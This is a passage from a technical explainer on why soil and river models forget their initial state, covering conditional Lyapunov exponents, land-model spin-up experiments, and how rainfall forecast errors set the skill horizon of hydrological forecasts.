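Rain that fell $k$ days ago counts 37% as much as rain falling now. After a few memory times, the first term is negligible and the storage depends only on recent rain. Errors in the rainfall input are a separate problem because they enter through the second term.

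### Nonlinear stores and conditional Lyapunov exponents

Real soils do not lose a fixed fraction of their water each day. Let the loss be any function $L(S)$ of the storage, and let $D = S_1 - S_2$ be the difference between two copies under the same rain. Then

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\left[L(S_1)-L(S_2)\right] \approx -L'(S)\,D$$

where the approximation holds for small differences. The rain cancels again, and the gap closes whenever the wetter copy loses water faster than the drier one. The slope $L'(S)$ takes the place of $1/k$, so the memory time now changes with the wetness of the soil.

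The long-term average of this rate is the conditional Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small differences in a response system grow or shrink when both copies receive identical forcing:

$$\lambda_c = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{D(0)\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\left|\frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right| = -\overline{L'(S)}$$

The bar stands for an average over time. For the linear reservoir, the exponent is $-1/k$, or −0.033 per day when $k$ is 30 days. The exponent is conditional because it depends on the forcing, so the same soil can have different values in wet and dry climates. A model with several soil layers, snow and temperatures has as many conditional exponents as variables, and small differences fade in the long run if the largest exponent is negative.

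Contraction is a stronger property. According to *Contraction Analysis of Nonlinear Distributed Systems*, a system is contracting if it forgets initial conditions and temporary disturbances exponentially fast. The distance $d$ between any two of its trajectories then obeys

$$d(t) \le C\,d(0)\,e^{-ct}$$

with positive constants $C$ and $c$, whether or not the two started close together. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) points out that this kind of convergence carries over to systems whose equations change with time, without extra conditions. A soil under changing weather is such a system. *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis* (2012) describes the common destination as a unique steady-state solution, but "steady" does not mean constant. The solution rises and falls with the forcing.

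The error in one variable can grow for a while even though the system as a whole is contracting, because the distance may weight some variables more than others and $C$ may be larger than one. For example, the error in an upper soil layer can grow when surplus water moves into it from a lower layer.

A negative conditional Lyapunov exponent guarantees only that small differences between copies of a system under the same forcing shrink in the long run. If that forcing allows two or more lasting regimes, copies that start in different regimes may never converge. In some forced systems, even small differences do not shrink over time.

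Equations for the exponents are often hard to solve, but a researcher can run the model twice instead. In this auxiliary-system test, a second copy of the response has the same equations, parameters and driving signal but starts from a different state. If the two copies converge, the driver alone determines their behaviour. *Effect of noise on generalized synchronization of chaos* (2013) adds the condition that both copies start in the same basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to the same long-run behaviour.

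*Generalized Synchronization of Coupled Chaotic Systems* (2014) applies the test to two Rössler systems, each a set of three equations that behaves chaotically on its own. One system drives the other, the response, which has different parameters. The response and its copy remained unrelated at a coupling strength of 0.15 but moved together at 0.20. A single average exponent would hide long transients and occasional bursts of disagreement, but the test can reveal them, as Quian Quiroga, Arnhold and Grassberger note in *Learning Driver-Response Relationships from Synchronization Patterns*.

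Physicists call the converged condition generalised synchronisation. Rulkov and colleagues (1995) studied it in *Generalized synchronization of chaos in directionally coupled chaotic systems*, for a driver $x$ that acts on a response $y$ without feedback. The two are synchronised in this sense if

$$y(t) = \phi(x(t))$$

for some function $\phi$. In ordinary synchronisation $y$ would have to equal $x$, which makes no sense for soil water and wind.

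Soil water depends on weeks of past rain, yet it could be a function of the atmosphere's present state, because the present state of a deterministic system determines its past as well as its future. Today's atmosphere therefore contains, in principle, the information about last month's rain, but nobody could extract it in practice, and a measurement of the soil is a far better record.

Even a system that is chaotic on its own can lose its sensitivity to the initial state under strong enough forcing. Eroglu, Lamb and Pereira (2017), in *Synchronization of Chaos*, derive the condition for two identical systems that pull each other together with strength $\alpha$. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest Lyapunov exponent of one system alone. The pull adds damping to the difference $z$ between the two, so that

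$$|z(t)| \le C\,e^{(\Lambda-2\alpha)t}$$

In Lorenz's simplified three-equation model of convection from 1963, $\Lambda$ is about 0.906 per unit of model time, so the two systems synchronise for any $\alpha$ above about 0.45. If the coupling acts on only one system, the factor of two disappears and $\alpha$ must exceed 0.906. Eroglu and colleagues warn that $C$ can vary from one trajectory to another, so the time the systems take to synchronise can vary too.

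### A chaotic atmosphere above a stable soil

The atmosphere and the soil can also form a single system with one list of Lyapunov exponents. The pair of error equations for air and river also holds for air and soil, as long as the soil does not affect the air. In matrix form, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix} e^{\text{air}} \\ e^{\text{soil}} \end{pmatrix}_{t+1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} A & 0 \\ b & a \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} e^{\text{air}} \\ e^{\text{soil}} \end{pmatrix}_t$$

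The zero at the top right means that the soil does not influence the air. A forecast of many steps multiplies many matrices of this form, and their product also has a zero at the top right. The top-left block of the product is the product of all the $A$s, and the bottom-right block is the product of all the $a$s. The first gives the Lyapunov exponents of the atmosphere alone, and the second gives the conditional exponents of the soil. Together they are the exponents of the joint system. In *Generalized synchronization*, Hramov also explains that the exponents split this way because the driver evolves independently of the response.

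The result also makes sense without matrices. An error only in the soil cannot reach the air, so it shrinks at the soil's own rate. An error in the air grows as it would if there were no soil.

For example, adding a linear soil reservoir with a memory time of 30 days to the 1,449-variable atmosphere that Vannitsem describes gives a joint system with 1,450 Lyapunov exponents. The new exponent is −0.033 per day. The largest is still 0.23 per day, so the joint system is chaotic by the usual definition, as it would be with any stable soil. Calling the joint system chaotic therefore does not identify the component in which errors grow. An error in the soil's initial state still fades, while an error in the air grows and eventually reaches the soil through errors in rainfall.

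Quian Quiroga and colleagues calculated both sets of exponents for a chaotic Rössler system driving Lorenz's 1963 equations. In one version, the driver had exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −50. The Lorenz equations were chaotic even without the driver, with a largest exponent of about 0.84. At coupling strengths above 2.9, the largest conditional exponent of the Lorenz equations was negative, so two copies of them with the same driver would converge. The joint system was still chaotic because the driver had a positive exponent. The largest conditional exponent was also negative at coupling strengths between 2.1 and 2.7, but not between 2.7 and 2.9, so stronger forcing does not always make a response more stable.

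The split also affects attempts to detect chaos in measurements. Rearranging the reservoir equation gives

$$P = \frac{dS}{dt} + \frac{S}{k}$$

so a perfect record of the storage contains a perfect record of the rain. Quian Quiroga and colleagues make the general argument that a driver's state can usually be recovered from the response and its rate of change. An analyst who estimates a Lyapunov exponent from a long record of soil moisture or river flow may therefore find a positive value that belongs to the weather. That would not show that errors in the soil's or river's own initial state grow.

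### Why stores of water and heat converge

Drainage usually increases steeply with wetness, so a wetter soil loses an initial error faster. Suppose that a soil holding 150 mm of water drains at 3 mm a day, and that drainage $L$ is proportional to the cube of the storage $S$. The local memory time is $1/L'(S) = S/(3L)$, which is 17 days at 150 mm. At 75 mm, drainage falls to 0.375 mm a day and the memory time rises to 67 days, four times as long.

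Evaporation has a similar effect as long as a shortage of water limits it, because drier soil then loses water more slowly than a wetter copy. Once the soil is wet enough for sunlight and the dryness of the air to set the rate, extra water no longer increases evaporation. The slope of $L$ is then close to zero, and evaporation does almost nothing to reduce the error. In winter, evaporation is low everywhere, and errors in soil moisture last longer.

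Saturation can remove an error in soil water in a single day. If a soil can hold 150 mm and two copies of the model start with 100 mm and 120 mm, a 60 mm storm fills both and removes the difference in storage. The first copy sheds 10 mm as runoff and the second 30 mm, so the 20 mm error moves into the runoff forecast.

Snow behaves similarly over a whole season. In freezing weather a snowpack loses almost no water, so an error in its water content stays nearly constant for months. Once all the snow has melted in both copies, the difference in snow is exactly zero. If a pack starts with 40 mm too much water and melts at 10 mm a day, it disappears four days late and the extra 40 mm goes into the soil and rivers. Exponential decay describes neither process well, and a difference that reaches exactly zero formally has an exponent of minus infinity.

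Radiation and heat exchange with the air damp errors in surface temperature. In the ocean model that Vannitsem uses, the water loses heat to the air in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air, and it emits thermal radiation in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If two copies of the ocean have different temperatures under the same air and sunlight, the warmer one therefore cools faster.

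At 15 °C, a surface that is one degree too warm radiates about 5.4 watts per square metre too much. Radiation alone would give the top 10 cm of a typical soil a memory time of about half a day, and the top 50 metres of the ocean about 14 months. Heat exchange with the air shortens both times. The estimate assumes that the air stays the same in both copies, although a warm ocean also warms the air above it.

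Heat deeper in the ground has to reach the surface before it can escape. For a soil layer of thickness $H$ with a prescribed surface temperature and no heat flow through its base, the slowest part of an initial error has a memory time of

$$k = \frac{4H^2}{\pi^2\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the thermal diffusivity. With a typical value of 0.5 square millimetres per second, that is about two hours for a 10 cm layer and more than five weeks for a 2 m layer. Doubling the depth quadruples the memory time.

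### How long land models take to converge

Spin-up is land modellers' term for the period in which a model still depends on its starting values. A spin-up experiment in which runs from different starting states receive the same prescribed weather is an auxiliary-system test. The test does not require physical equations, so it also applies to aiLand, the machine-learning emulator of a land-surface model that Wesselkamp and colleagues use as a case study.

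In *Land surface model spin-up behavior in the North American Land Data Assimilation* (2003), Cosgrove, Lohmann and colleagues ran a land model called Mosaic through the same year of weather 11 times from each of three starting states. The Control run started with soil moisture from a reanalysis, the Wet run with saturated soil and the Dry run with dry soil. The Control run stopped drifting for practical purposes after about one year. The Wet run took one to two years longer than the Control run to reach equilibrium, and the Dry run three to four years longer.

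Mallard, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Examining spin-up behaviour within WRF dynamical downscaling applications*, summarise the explanation for the slow Dry run. Soil that is too wet can start losing its surplus to evaporation at once, but soil that is too dry can't make up its deficit until it rains.

This is consistent with the equation for the gap between two copies, even though the rain cancels from that equation. A very dry copy loses almost no water, so the gap closes at the rate the reference copy loses water. If the reference is in balance with its climate, that rate on average equals the rainfall. A soil that starts 200 mm too dry in a place with 300 mm of rain a year therefore needs at least eight months to catch up. This limit does not apply to a soil that starts too wet. The same reasoning suggests that a dry start should be a bigger problem in a dry climate, and Cosgrove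 and colleagues found that spin-up times across the continent correlated most strongly with precipitation and temperature, though they could not identify a single cause.

The thresholds in the study also give a rough memory time. Mallard and colleagues describe practical equilibrium as a change of less than 1% from one annual cycle to the next, and fine-scale equilibrium as a change of less than 0.01%. The Control run reached the fine-scale threshold after 5.5 years, about 4.5 years after the practical one. An exponential decay by a factor of 100 takes 4.6 memory times, so the slow part of the Control run had a memory time of roughly one year, much longer than the 30 days in the reservoir example. But the last of an initial error remains in the slowest parts of the model, so this estimate is a poor guide to how fast most of the error disappeared.

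Spin-up times differ between variables and between models. In the experiment, moisture in the root zone and in the whole soil column converged slowly, while evaporation and deep soil temperature converged faster. Cosgrove and colleagues compared four land models in simulations of three years' weather, and most reached rough equilibrium within one to two years. Sacramento was the fastest, followed by Mosaic, VIC and Noah. Each model converges to its own equilibrium, so the same starting value can be too wet for one and too dry for another. The reanalysis values were generally too moist for the two fastest models and too dry for the two slowest, which fits the difference between the Wet and Dry runs, although the models also differ in structure.

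Mallard and colleagues studied convergence in a regional climate model that simulates the atmosphere and land over the United States. They compared two runs that took their boundary conditions from the same global climate model. One started in October 1974 and the other in October 1994, so the older run had 20 years to lose its dependence on its starting values before the comparison began. The newer run began with generally wetter and cooler soil.

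The average difference in air temperature two metres above the ground fell from about 0.4 °C to less than 0.1 °C within three months, then rose to about 0.15 °C the following summer. Low evaporation in winter had left the surplus water in the deeper soil, and in summer it evaporated and cooled the surface. From 1996 on, the difference stayed below 0.05 °C. A test that ended after three months would have suggested that spin-up was complete.

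For a stricter comparison, the researchers took a year of daily values from each run at every grid point and tested whether the two distributions differed significantly. They moved the one-year window forward until the difference was no longer significant at most grid points in a region. The table gives the start of that window, in months after October 1994.

| Region | Soil moisture, top 10 cm (months) | Soil temperature, 1–2 m deep (months) |
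|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| West | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| Northeast | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| Southwest | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| South | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Southeast | 18.5 | 10.8 |
| Ohio Valley | 32.6 | 11.0 |
| Upper Midwest | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Northern Rockies and Plains | 50.6 | 22.7 |

Moisture in the bottom layer took even longer, 37 months in the West and 55 in the Northwest. Across the country, most grid points did not meet the criterion during the 11-year comparison. Mallard and colleagues also cite a 2020 European study by Jerez and colleagues, in which air temperature and precipitation settled within a week but deep soil moisture had not after a year.

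The regional convergence times depend on the size of the initial error as well as on each region's memory, and the regions with the longest times had some of the largest initial differences. This is probably why the relatively dry West converged faster than the Upper Midwest.

The experiment also tests contraction less cleanly than the one by Cosgrove and colleagues, because the two runs did not receive identical weather. The wetter soil in the newer run increased summer rainfall by about 5 mm a month, and the regional atmosphere can produce different local storms even from the same boundary conditions. The statistical test also treats 365 daily values as independent, although deep soil moisture barely changes from one day to the next, so small differences in rainfall between the runs could keep the soil-moisture distributions "significantly" different long after the initial error had gone.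 The longest times in the table are therefore better read as upper estimates.

All of this evidence comes from models, because nobody can prepare two identical copies of a real catchment. Quian Quiroga and colleagues describe an alternative that can be used with real data, which is to find times when the driver was in similar states and check whether the response was too. For a soil with a memory time of several months, this would require two seasons of similar weather, and even long records contain few good matches.

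Agreement between runs also does not show that their common state is correct. The usual way to prepare a land model, according to *Evaluation of 10 Methods for Initializing a Land Surface Model*, is to repeat a single year of weather until the model reaches equilibrium. Anything unusual about that year then accumulates in the soil. In a linear reservoir with a memory time of five years, one year with 20% more rain than normal should raise the storage by 3.6%. Repeating that year to equilibrium raises the storage by the full 20%, and runs from every starting state converge to the same wrong value.

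## How errors in the forcing limit forecasts of rivers and soils

Once a soil or river model's starting state no longer affects its output, that output depends entirely on the weather data that drive the model. In a real forecast, those data are also forecast, so new errors enter the modeled water storage every day.

### How a store adds up rainfall errors

Let the forecast rain be $P + \delta P$, where $P$ is the rain that actually falls. Subtracting the true linear reservoir from the forecast one gives an equation for the error $e$ in the stored water:

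$$\frac{de}{dt} = \delta P - \frac{e}{k}, \qquad e(t) = e(0)\,e^{-t/k} + \int_0^t e^{-(t-s)/k}\,\delta P(s)\,ds$$

The first term is the initial error, which decays over time. The integral adds up every rainfall error since the start, each multiplied by $e^{-\text{age}/k}$. If the forecast misses a 20 mm storm, the modelled store is then 20 mm too dry. Half of that error remains after three weeks if the memory time is 30 days, but with a memory time of 2 days, less than 1 mm remains after six days.

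A slow store therefore keeps a rainfall error for longer, yet it is easier to forecast because storage smooths and delays the effect of rain.

With smoothing, each storm changes the outflow less. The outflow is $S/k$, so a 20 mm storm raises it by 10 mm a day when $k$ is 2 days but by only 0.67 mm a day when $k$ is 30. Errors of opposite sign also cancel. If a storm forecast for Tuesday arrives on Wednesday, by Wednesday evening the forecast storage is wrong by 0.7 mm in the slow store ($k$ = 30) and 7.9 mm in the fast one ($k$ = 2). If the errors are independent from day to day, however, smoothing alone does not improve skill relative to climatology, because it reduces the river's normal variation by the same factor as the errors.

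The delay between rainfall and outflow extends the forecast. Water stays in a linear reservoir for $k$ days on average, so when $k$ is large, much of next week's outflow is already stored today and doesn't depend on the rain forecast. Large river networks add travel time. If water takes five days to reach a gauge, the flow there depends only on rain that fell at least five days earlier, so the forecast extends five days further.

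If the rain forecast is too wet by $b$ every day, the errors don't cancel, and the storage error grows towards $bk$, where $k$ is the memory time in days. For a bias of 0.5 mm a day and a memory time of 30 days, the error is 9.5 mm after a month and approaches 15 mm.

### A simple skill horizon

Suppose that a forecaster knows today's storage exactly, knows the rain exactly up to day $T$, and knows nothing about the rain after that except its long-term mean. The real rain after day $T$ varies around this mean, independently from day to day. Writing $S'$ for the departure of storage from its own mean, the truth after day $T$ is

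$$S'(t) = S'(T)\,e^{-(t-T)/k} + N(t)$$

where $N$ is the effect of the unpredictable rain. The forecast contains only the first term. Since $N$ is unrelated to $S'(T)$, and the storage has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at both times, the correlation between forecast and truth is

$$\frac{e^{-2(t-T)/k}\,\sigma^2}{e^{-(t-T)/k}\,\sigma\cdot\sigma} = e^{-(t-T)/k}$$

The forecast reaches the lowest correlation $r$ that the user will tolerate at

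$$t_r = T + k\,\ln\frac{1}{r}$$

The table gives this horizon in days for $T = 10$.

| Memory time $k$ (days) | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 16.9 | 26.1 |
| 30 | 16.7 | 30.8 | 58.3 |

The horizon for the fast store is little longer than that of the rain forecast, while the horizon for the slow store depends mostly on the memory time and the user's tolerance for error. One more day of accurate rain forecasts adds one day to every horizon in the table. Skill is modest at the longer horizons, since at a correlation of 0.5 the mean squared error is still 75% of climatology's.

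The result holds for a forecast that uses the mean rain after day $T$, or the average of a large ensemble. A single run with realistic but randomly chosen rain has a correlation of only $e^{-2(t-T)/k}$, because its rain adds variation unrelated to the truth. At $r = 0.5$ and $k = 30$ days, this shortens the horizon from 30.8 days to 20.4.

Errors in the starting state or in the model shorten the horizon. Wet and dry spells tend to lengthen it, because the rain just before day $T$ helps predict the rain just after. The memory time of a real soil changes with its wetness and the season.

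The sharp cut-off at day $T$ is the least realistic assumption, since real rain forecasts get worse gradually. Let $\rho(s)$ be the correlation between forecast and actual rain $s$ days ahead, and suppose that the forecaster moves each day's rain towards its mean as this correlation falls. The squared correlation $R^2$ between forecast and true storage is then

$$R^2(t) = e^{-2t/k} + \frac{2}{k}\int_0^t e^{-2(t-s)/k}\,\rho(s)^2\,ds$$

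The first term comes from the known starting storage. The integral weights each day's rain by how well the forecaster knew it and how much of its effect remains.

If the correlation of the rain forecast halves every five days, the storage forecast falls to a correlation of 0.5 after 6.2 days for $k = 2$ and after 24.9 days for $k = 30$. The simple formula gives the same horizons with $T$ set to 4.8 and 4.1 days, respectively. It remains a good guide if $T$ is roughly the day when the rain forecast's correlation reaches one half, but the forecast no longer starts to fail suddenly on a particular day.

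### Limits measured in catchments

A Swiss study isolated forcing error unusually well. In *Exploring the Use of European Weather Regimes for Improving User-Relevant Hydrological Forecasts*, Chang, Bogner and colleagues (2023) ran a hydrological model for 300 catchments, with a median area of 117 square kilometres, on 32-day weather forecasts. They compared the results with a reference run of the same model driven by observed weather. Each forecast started from the reference run, so the initial error was zero, and both runs had the same errors in the model and its parameters. Any difference between them therefore came from the weather input.

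Earlier work cited by Chang and colleagues found that European forecasts of weekly rain lose their skill after about one week, and temperature forecasts after two to three. Daily river forecasts stay skillful slightly longer than the rain forecasts. Bogner, Zappa and colleagues write in *How can we extend the horizon of skillful hydrological predictions?* that skill approaches zero after 10 to 14 days in most case studies of small mountain catchments. The formula gives a similar limit for a memory time of a few days.

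Bogner and colleagues forecast further ahead by simplifying the prediction. They averaged the forecasts over each week and predicted only whether the week would fall in the lowest, middle or highest third of its climatology. With bias-corrected weather forecasts, these predictions kept some skill for three weeks. Statistically correcting the hydrological output extended this to four weeks.

Forecasts were also better for the slow parts of a catchment than for the fast ones, as the formula predicts. Chang and colleagues cite a 2018 study of 307 Swiss catchments in which hydrological forecasts had decent skill despite poor rain forecasts, especially for baseflow, the part of a river's flow that drains slowly from groundwater.

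In the Alps, uncorrected runoff forecasts were often worse than climatology from the first week. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the complicated way in which snow and ice produce runoff. But the reference run used the same model, with the same snow and ice, so the forecasts must have first departed from it because of errors in the weather forecast, which the snow and ice may have amplified. Correcting the bias in forecast temperature and rain helped most in the first week, which suggests that much of the error was systematic.

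ECMWF (2022) evaluated 20 years of retrospective river forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) at 6,013 catchments worldwide. It measured error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the distance between a forecast distribution and what happened. Median skill relative to a no-change forecast fell from 0.78 at 3 days to 0.47 at 10 days, which means the forecast's error rose from 22% to 53% of the no-change error, although a no-change forecast also gets worse with time. The forecasts were scored against GloFAS's own reanalysis, so errors in the river model largely cancel, and skill against river gauges would probably be lower.

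Larger and slower catchments can keep some skill for a month. Brum and Schwanenberg (2022), in *Long-term evaluation of the Sub-seasonal to Seasonal (S2S) dataset*, ran a model of Germany's Upper Main catchment (roughly 2,000 square kilometres) on daily forecasts from nine weather centres for 2015 to 2020. Rain forecasts got worse until about day 10 to 14 and then levelled off, while river forecasts kept getting worse until about day 30 to 40. If both levelled off at a correlation near 0.1, the horizon formula gives a memory time of about 10 days for this gap of about 23 days.

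The estimate of a month is probably optimistic because, as Brum and Schwanenberg acknowledge, their method for estimating the starting state assumed full knowledge of the observations, which made the river forecasts look better than they would be in practice. The limit also depends on how the forecasts are scored. For high flows, those exceeded 10% of the time, most of the river forecasts distinguished events from non-events better than chance for only about 20 days. For rain, the ensemble average was less accurate than climatology after five to seven days, although the full ensemble still contained useful information.

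### Why longer averages are easier to forecast

Graham, Browell and colleagues (2021), in *The application of sub-seasonal to seasonal (S2S) predictions for hydropower forecasting*, studied a reservoir in the Scottish Highlands where water stored in the catchment adds almost nothing to the inflow forecast. The hillsides are steep, the soil holds little water, and most rain reaches the reservoir within a day. The correlation between weekly rain and weekly inflow was 0.90. The team forecast the inflow from ECMWF's rain forecasts with a linear regression, without a separate hydrological model.

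The skill of the weekly rain forecasts, measured by a version of the CRPS relative to climatology, was 0.45 in week 1, 0.10 in week 2 and negative from week 3 on. The simple inflow forecasts also had skill for only two weeks. After statistical calibration, the weekly forecasts had a skill of only 0.01 to 0.03 in weeks 3 to 6.

Graham and colleagues describe this as breaking the 14-day horizon, which is generous. In week 3, calibration raised the score by 0.14, so the uncalibrated score must have been about −0.11. Most of the improvement therefore came from making an overconfident forecast more like climatology. The calibration also included a smooth seasonal cycle, while the reference climatology treated each calendar month as a block. Some of the remaining 0.01 to 0.03 may come from that difference rather than from skill in predicting the weather. In summer, skill in weeks 3 to 6 was not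 significantly above zero.

Averages over the whole forecast period did much better. The calibrated forecast of mean inflow over days 1 to 42 was about as skilful as the forecast for week 2 alone. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that inflow has no memory at all, that daily values are independent, and that the forecast is perfect for $T$ days and useless afterwards. The correlation for the mean over $n$ days is

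$$R = \sqrt{T/n}$$

With $T = 10$ and $n = 42$, this is 0.49, although the forecast contains no information about the last 32 days. Graham and colleagues similarly point out that forecasts of rain averaged over long periods get their skill mainly from the first two weeks.

Such a forecast is useful to a reservoir operator who needs the total inflow over six weeks, but not to someone who needs to know what will happen in week 6. Skill for the six-week total and skill for week 6 alone are easy to confuse because both can be described as "skill up to six weeks ahead".

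### Giving a river model worse weather

Keeping a river model unchanged while giving it less and less accurate weather data measures the effect of forcing errors more directly. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) did this in *AIFL* with a neural network that forecasts daily river flow. AIFL is a long short-term memory network, which carries an internal state from one day to the next, much as a catchment carries stored water. Its inputs are 180 days of weather data and fixed properties of the catchment, such as its soils and slopes.

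The researchers first trained AIFL on 40 years of reanalysis weather and then on ECMWF's one-day forecasts, so that it could adjust to their typical errors. The second stage barely changed the median river's score but improved many of the worst cases. In one New Zealand river, for example, it removed a persistent overestimate caused by forecasts with too much rain. Such training can correct systematic errors in the forcing, but the network still has no information about a storm that the weather forecast missed.

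They kept the network's weights fixed and gave it weather forecasts made one day ahead, then two, and so on up to ten. They scored the results against measured flow at 2,003 gauges from 2021 to 2024, using the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, bias and variability and equals 1 for a perfect match. The median score fell from 0.663 with one-day forecasts to 0.215 with ten-day forecasts. Nearly all of the loss was in the correlation. The average flow and its variability stayed about right, but the high and low flows came at the wrong times.

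The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) is a skill score based on mean squared error, with the river's mean flow as the reference. Its median was negative beyond day 5. This does not mean that the forecasts contained no information. For an unbiased forecast with realistic variability,

$$\text{NSE} = 2R - 1$$

which is negative whenever the correlation $R$ is below 0.5. At a correlation of 0.4 the NSE is −0.2, but shrinking every forecast departure from the mean to 40% of its size would raise it to +0.16.

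The test is also harsher than a real ten-day forecast. The paper's description implies that all 180 days of input came from forecasts of the same lead time, including days for which a real forecaster would already have observations. In the reservoir equation, if the rain input has the same correlation $\rho$ with the true rain on every past day, the storage also has correlation $\rho$ with the true storage, whatever the memory time. The test therefore removes the advantage of storage that the horizon formula describes. It shows that river forecasts depend heavily on the quality of the rain input, but it does not establish day 5 as the skill horizon.

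A single flood shows the same dependence under realistic conditions. During Storm Henk in January 2024, a small river at Straimont in Belgium peaked at about 57 cubic metres per second. AIFL's forecasts gave a clear flood signal six days ahead. The forecast from one day earlier missed the peak because its weather forecast had too little rain over the catchment and brought the main rainfall too late.

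In *Hapi*, Zhang, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) altered only the rainfall given to a neural network, also called Hapi, that forecasts river flow, runoff, snow and soil wetness across the contiguous United States for up to three days. They normally gave it reanalysis weather for the forecast period. In this experiment, they left the first day unchanged and multiplied later rainfall by a random factor that varied smoothly in space and time. At the strongest setting, the factor was typically between 0.4 and 2.7.

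The table shows the results for forecasts 48 hours ahead, after only one day of disturbed rain. The F1 score for floods accounts for both missed floods and false alarms, and is 1 when there are neither. A 100-year flood is a flow with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year.

| Score at 48 hours | No noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSE, all places and days together | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
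| F1, 1.5-year floods | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| F1, 5-year floods | 0.691 | 0.602 | 0.357 |
| F1, 20-year floods | 0.460 | 0.334 | 0.114 |
| F1, 100-year floods | 0.269 | 0.168 | 0.039 |

Hapi's overall fit (NSE) fell only from 0.990 to 0.987, while its score for 100-year floods fell by 86%. The NSE is so stable because it pools every river in the country, and most of the variance is the difference between large rivers and small streams. A no-change forecast already scores 0.985 at 48 hours, so the small drop in NSE removes more than half of Hapi's advantage over no change. Flood warnings depend on whether the predicted flow crosses a high threshold, and an error in a single day's rain can change whether it does.

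These scores do not predict how Hapi would perform on real weather forecasts. The random factor also raised the average rainfall, nominally by 65% at the strongest setting, so the scores worsened partly because of excess rain rather than uncertainty about it. But real forecasts also put storms in the wrong valley and predict rain on dry days, errors that multiplying the rainfall cannot produce. The scores again use the GloFAS reanalysis as the reference.

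With undisturbed weather, Hapi's median NSE at 3,881 US river gauges was 0.160 at one day, 0.165 at two and 0.159 at three. Over the same lead times, the median fell from 0.076 to 0.041 for the operational GloFAS forecasts, which used forecast weather, and from 0.070 to −0.108 for a no-change forecast. One would expect skill to stay constant with lead time in a forced system whose forcing is already known.

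The evidence is limited because the scores are low and three days is a short time. Model errors probably hide smaller changes at many gauges. Against the GloFAS reanalysis, where the starting flow was exact, Hapi's median NSE at individual grid cells did fall, from 0.902 to 0.776, even with the same reanalysis weather.

### Does atmospheric chaos still set the limit?

If weather drives the river and chaos limits the weather forecast, chaos also limits the river forecast. Calling the river a forced process might therefore seem to be only a change of name.

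The objection is right about the ultimate cause. If daily weather cannot be forecast beyond 15 days even with a nearly perfect start, then $T$ cannot exceed 15 days. At a tolerated correlation of 0.5, the horizon is at most 16.4 days for a store with a memory time of 2 days and 35.8 days for one with a memory time of 30 days. Better hydrology alone would not make it possible to forecast a rain-fed river's flow on a particular day many months ahead.

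But this limit comes from the river's driver, so better rain forecasts can extend the horizon. Better measurements of the river or soil can only bring a real forecast closer to the horizon, because the horizon formula already assumes that the starting storage is known perfectly. In experiments by Zhang, Sun and colleagues on mid-latitude weather, cutting the atmosphere's initial error tenfold extended weather forecasts by up to five days. By the horizon formula, river forecasts would gain as many days as the rain forecasts did.

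The German study allows a partial check, because Brum and Schwanenberg used one river model throughout while the weather centres improved their forecasts. For flows exceeded 30% of the time, the river forecasts in 2020 reached the same score as in 2015 at lead times 5 to 10 days longer. The river forecasts gained more where the rain forecasts gained more, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for the smaller of two nested catchments and 0.74 for the larger.

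Those correlations look stronger than they are because the gains came from smooth curves fitted to the scores, so neighbouring points are not independent. Five years is also short enough for a few easy or difficult seasons to affect them. Forecasts of the highest flows did not improve. The river forecasts also gained fewer days than the rain forecasts, whereas the formula predicts equal gains. Brum and Schwanenberg suggest that the river forecasts had less room to improve because they were already better. They also report that Pappenberger, Thielen and del Medico, in *The impact of weather forecast improvements on large scale hydrology*, found similar gains over a decade of European flood forecasts, with smaller gains in larger catchments.

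Extra information about the atmosphere can improve a river forecast even when the river model and its starting state stay the same. Chang and colleagues used the forecast strength of seven large-scale pressure patterns over the North Atlantic and Europe as input to a statistical correction scheme. This helped mainly from the third week on, when local rain forecasts had lost most of their skill. The benefit in real use is probably smaller, because they assigned forecasts to the training and test sets at random. Forecasts issued a few days apart cover mostly the same weeks, so many test cases closely resembled training cases.

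## What stored water adds to the forecast

Errors in the starting state of a soil or snowpack fade with time, so they do not limit a river forecast the way errors in the starting winds limit a weather forecast. A catchment's starting state still matters, however. In *An ensemble approach for attribution of hydrologic prediction uncertainty*, Wood and Lettenmaier (2008) point out that forecasters in the western United States can predict seasonal river volumes with useful accuracy up to six months ahead. Most of that accuracy comes from knowing how much snow is on the ground.

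### Sensitivity and memory

Sensitivity is the factor by which a small difference in the starting state grows or shrinks over a time $t$. For the linear reservoir it is $e^{-t/k}$, which is always below one. The starting anomaly is the difference between today's storage and the normal storage for the date. A store has memory for as long as this anomaly explains a noticeable part of what happens later.

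Let $\sigma_0^2$ be the variance of the starting storage from year to year, and $\sigma_N^2$ the variance that later weather has added by time $t$. If the weather does not depend on the starting storage, the share of the final variance that comes from the start is

$$m(t) = \frac{e^{-2t/k}\,\sigma_0^2}{e^{-2t/k}\,\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_N^2(t)}$$

The sensitivity is only one of three quantities in this formula. A starting anomaly can shrink by half and still determine the forecast if it was very large, or if weather over the forecast period varies little from year to year.

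Low sensitivity also means that a rough measurement of the starting state is good enough. If a snow survey leaves 10% of the year-to-year variance in snow unexplained, the forecast still keeps 90% of the skill that a perfect survey would give at every lead time, because the error fades as fast as the anomaly does. In the atmosphere, by contrast, even a small starting error grows until it ruins the forecast.

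A catchment can also have low sensitivity and almost no memory. In the steep Scottish catchment that Graham and colleagues studied, an error in the estimate of stored water disappears quickly, and so does the benefit of knowing how much is stored.

### Ensemble streamflow prediction and its reverse

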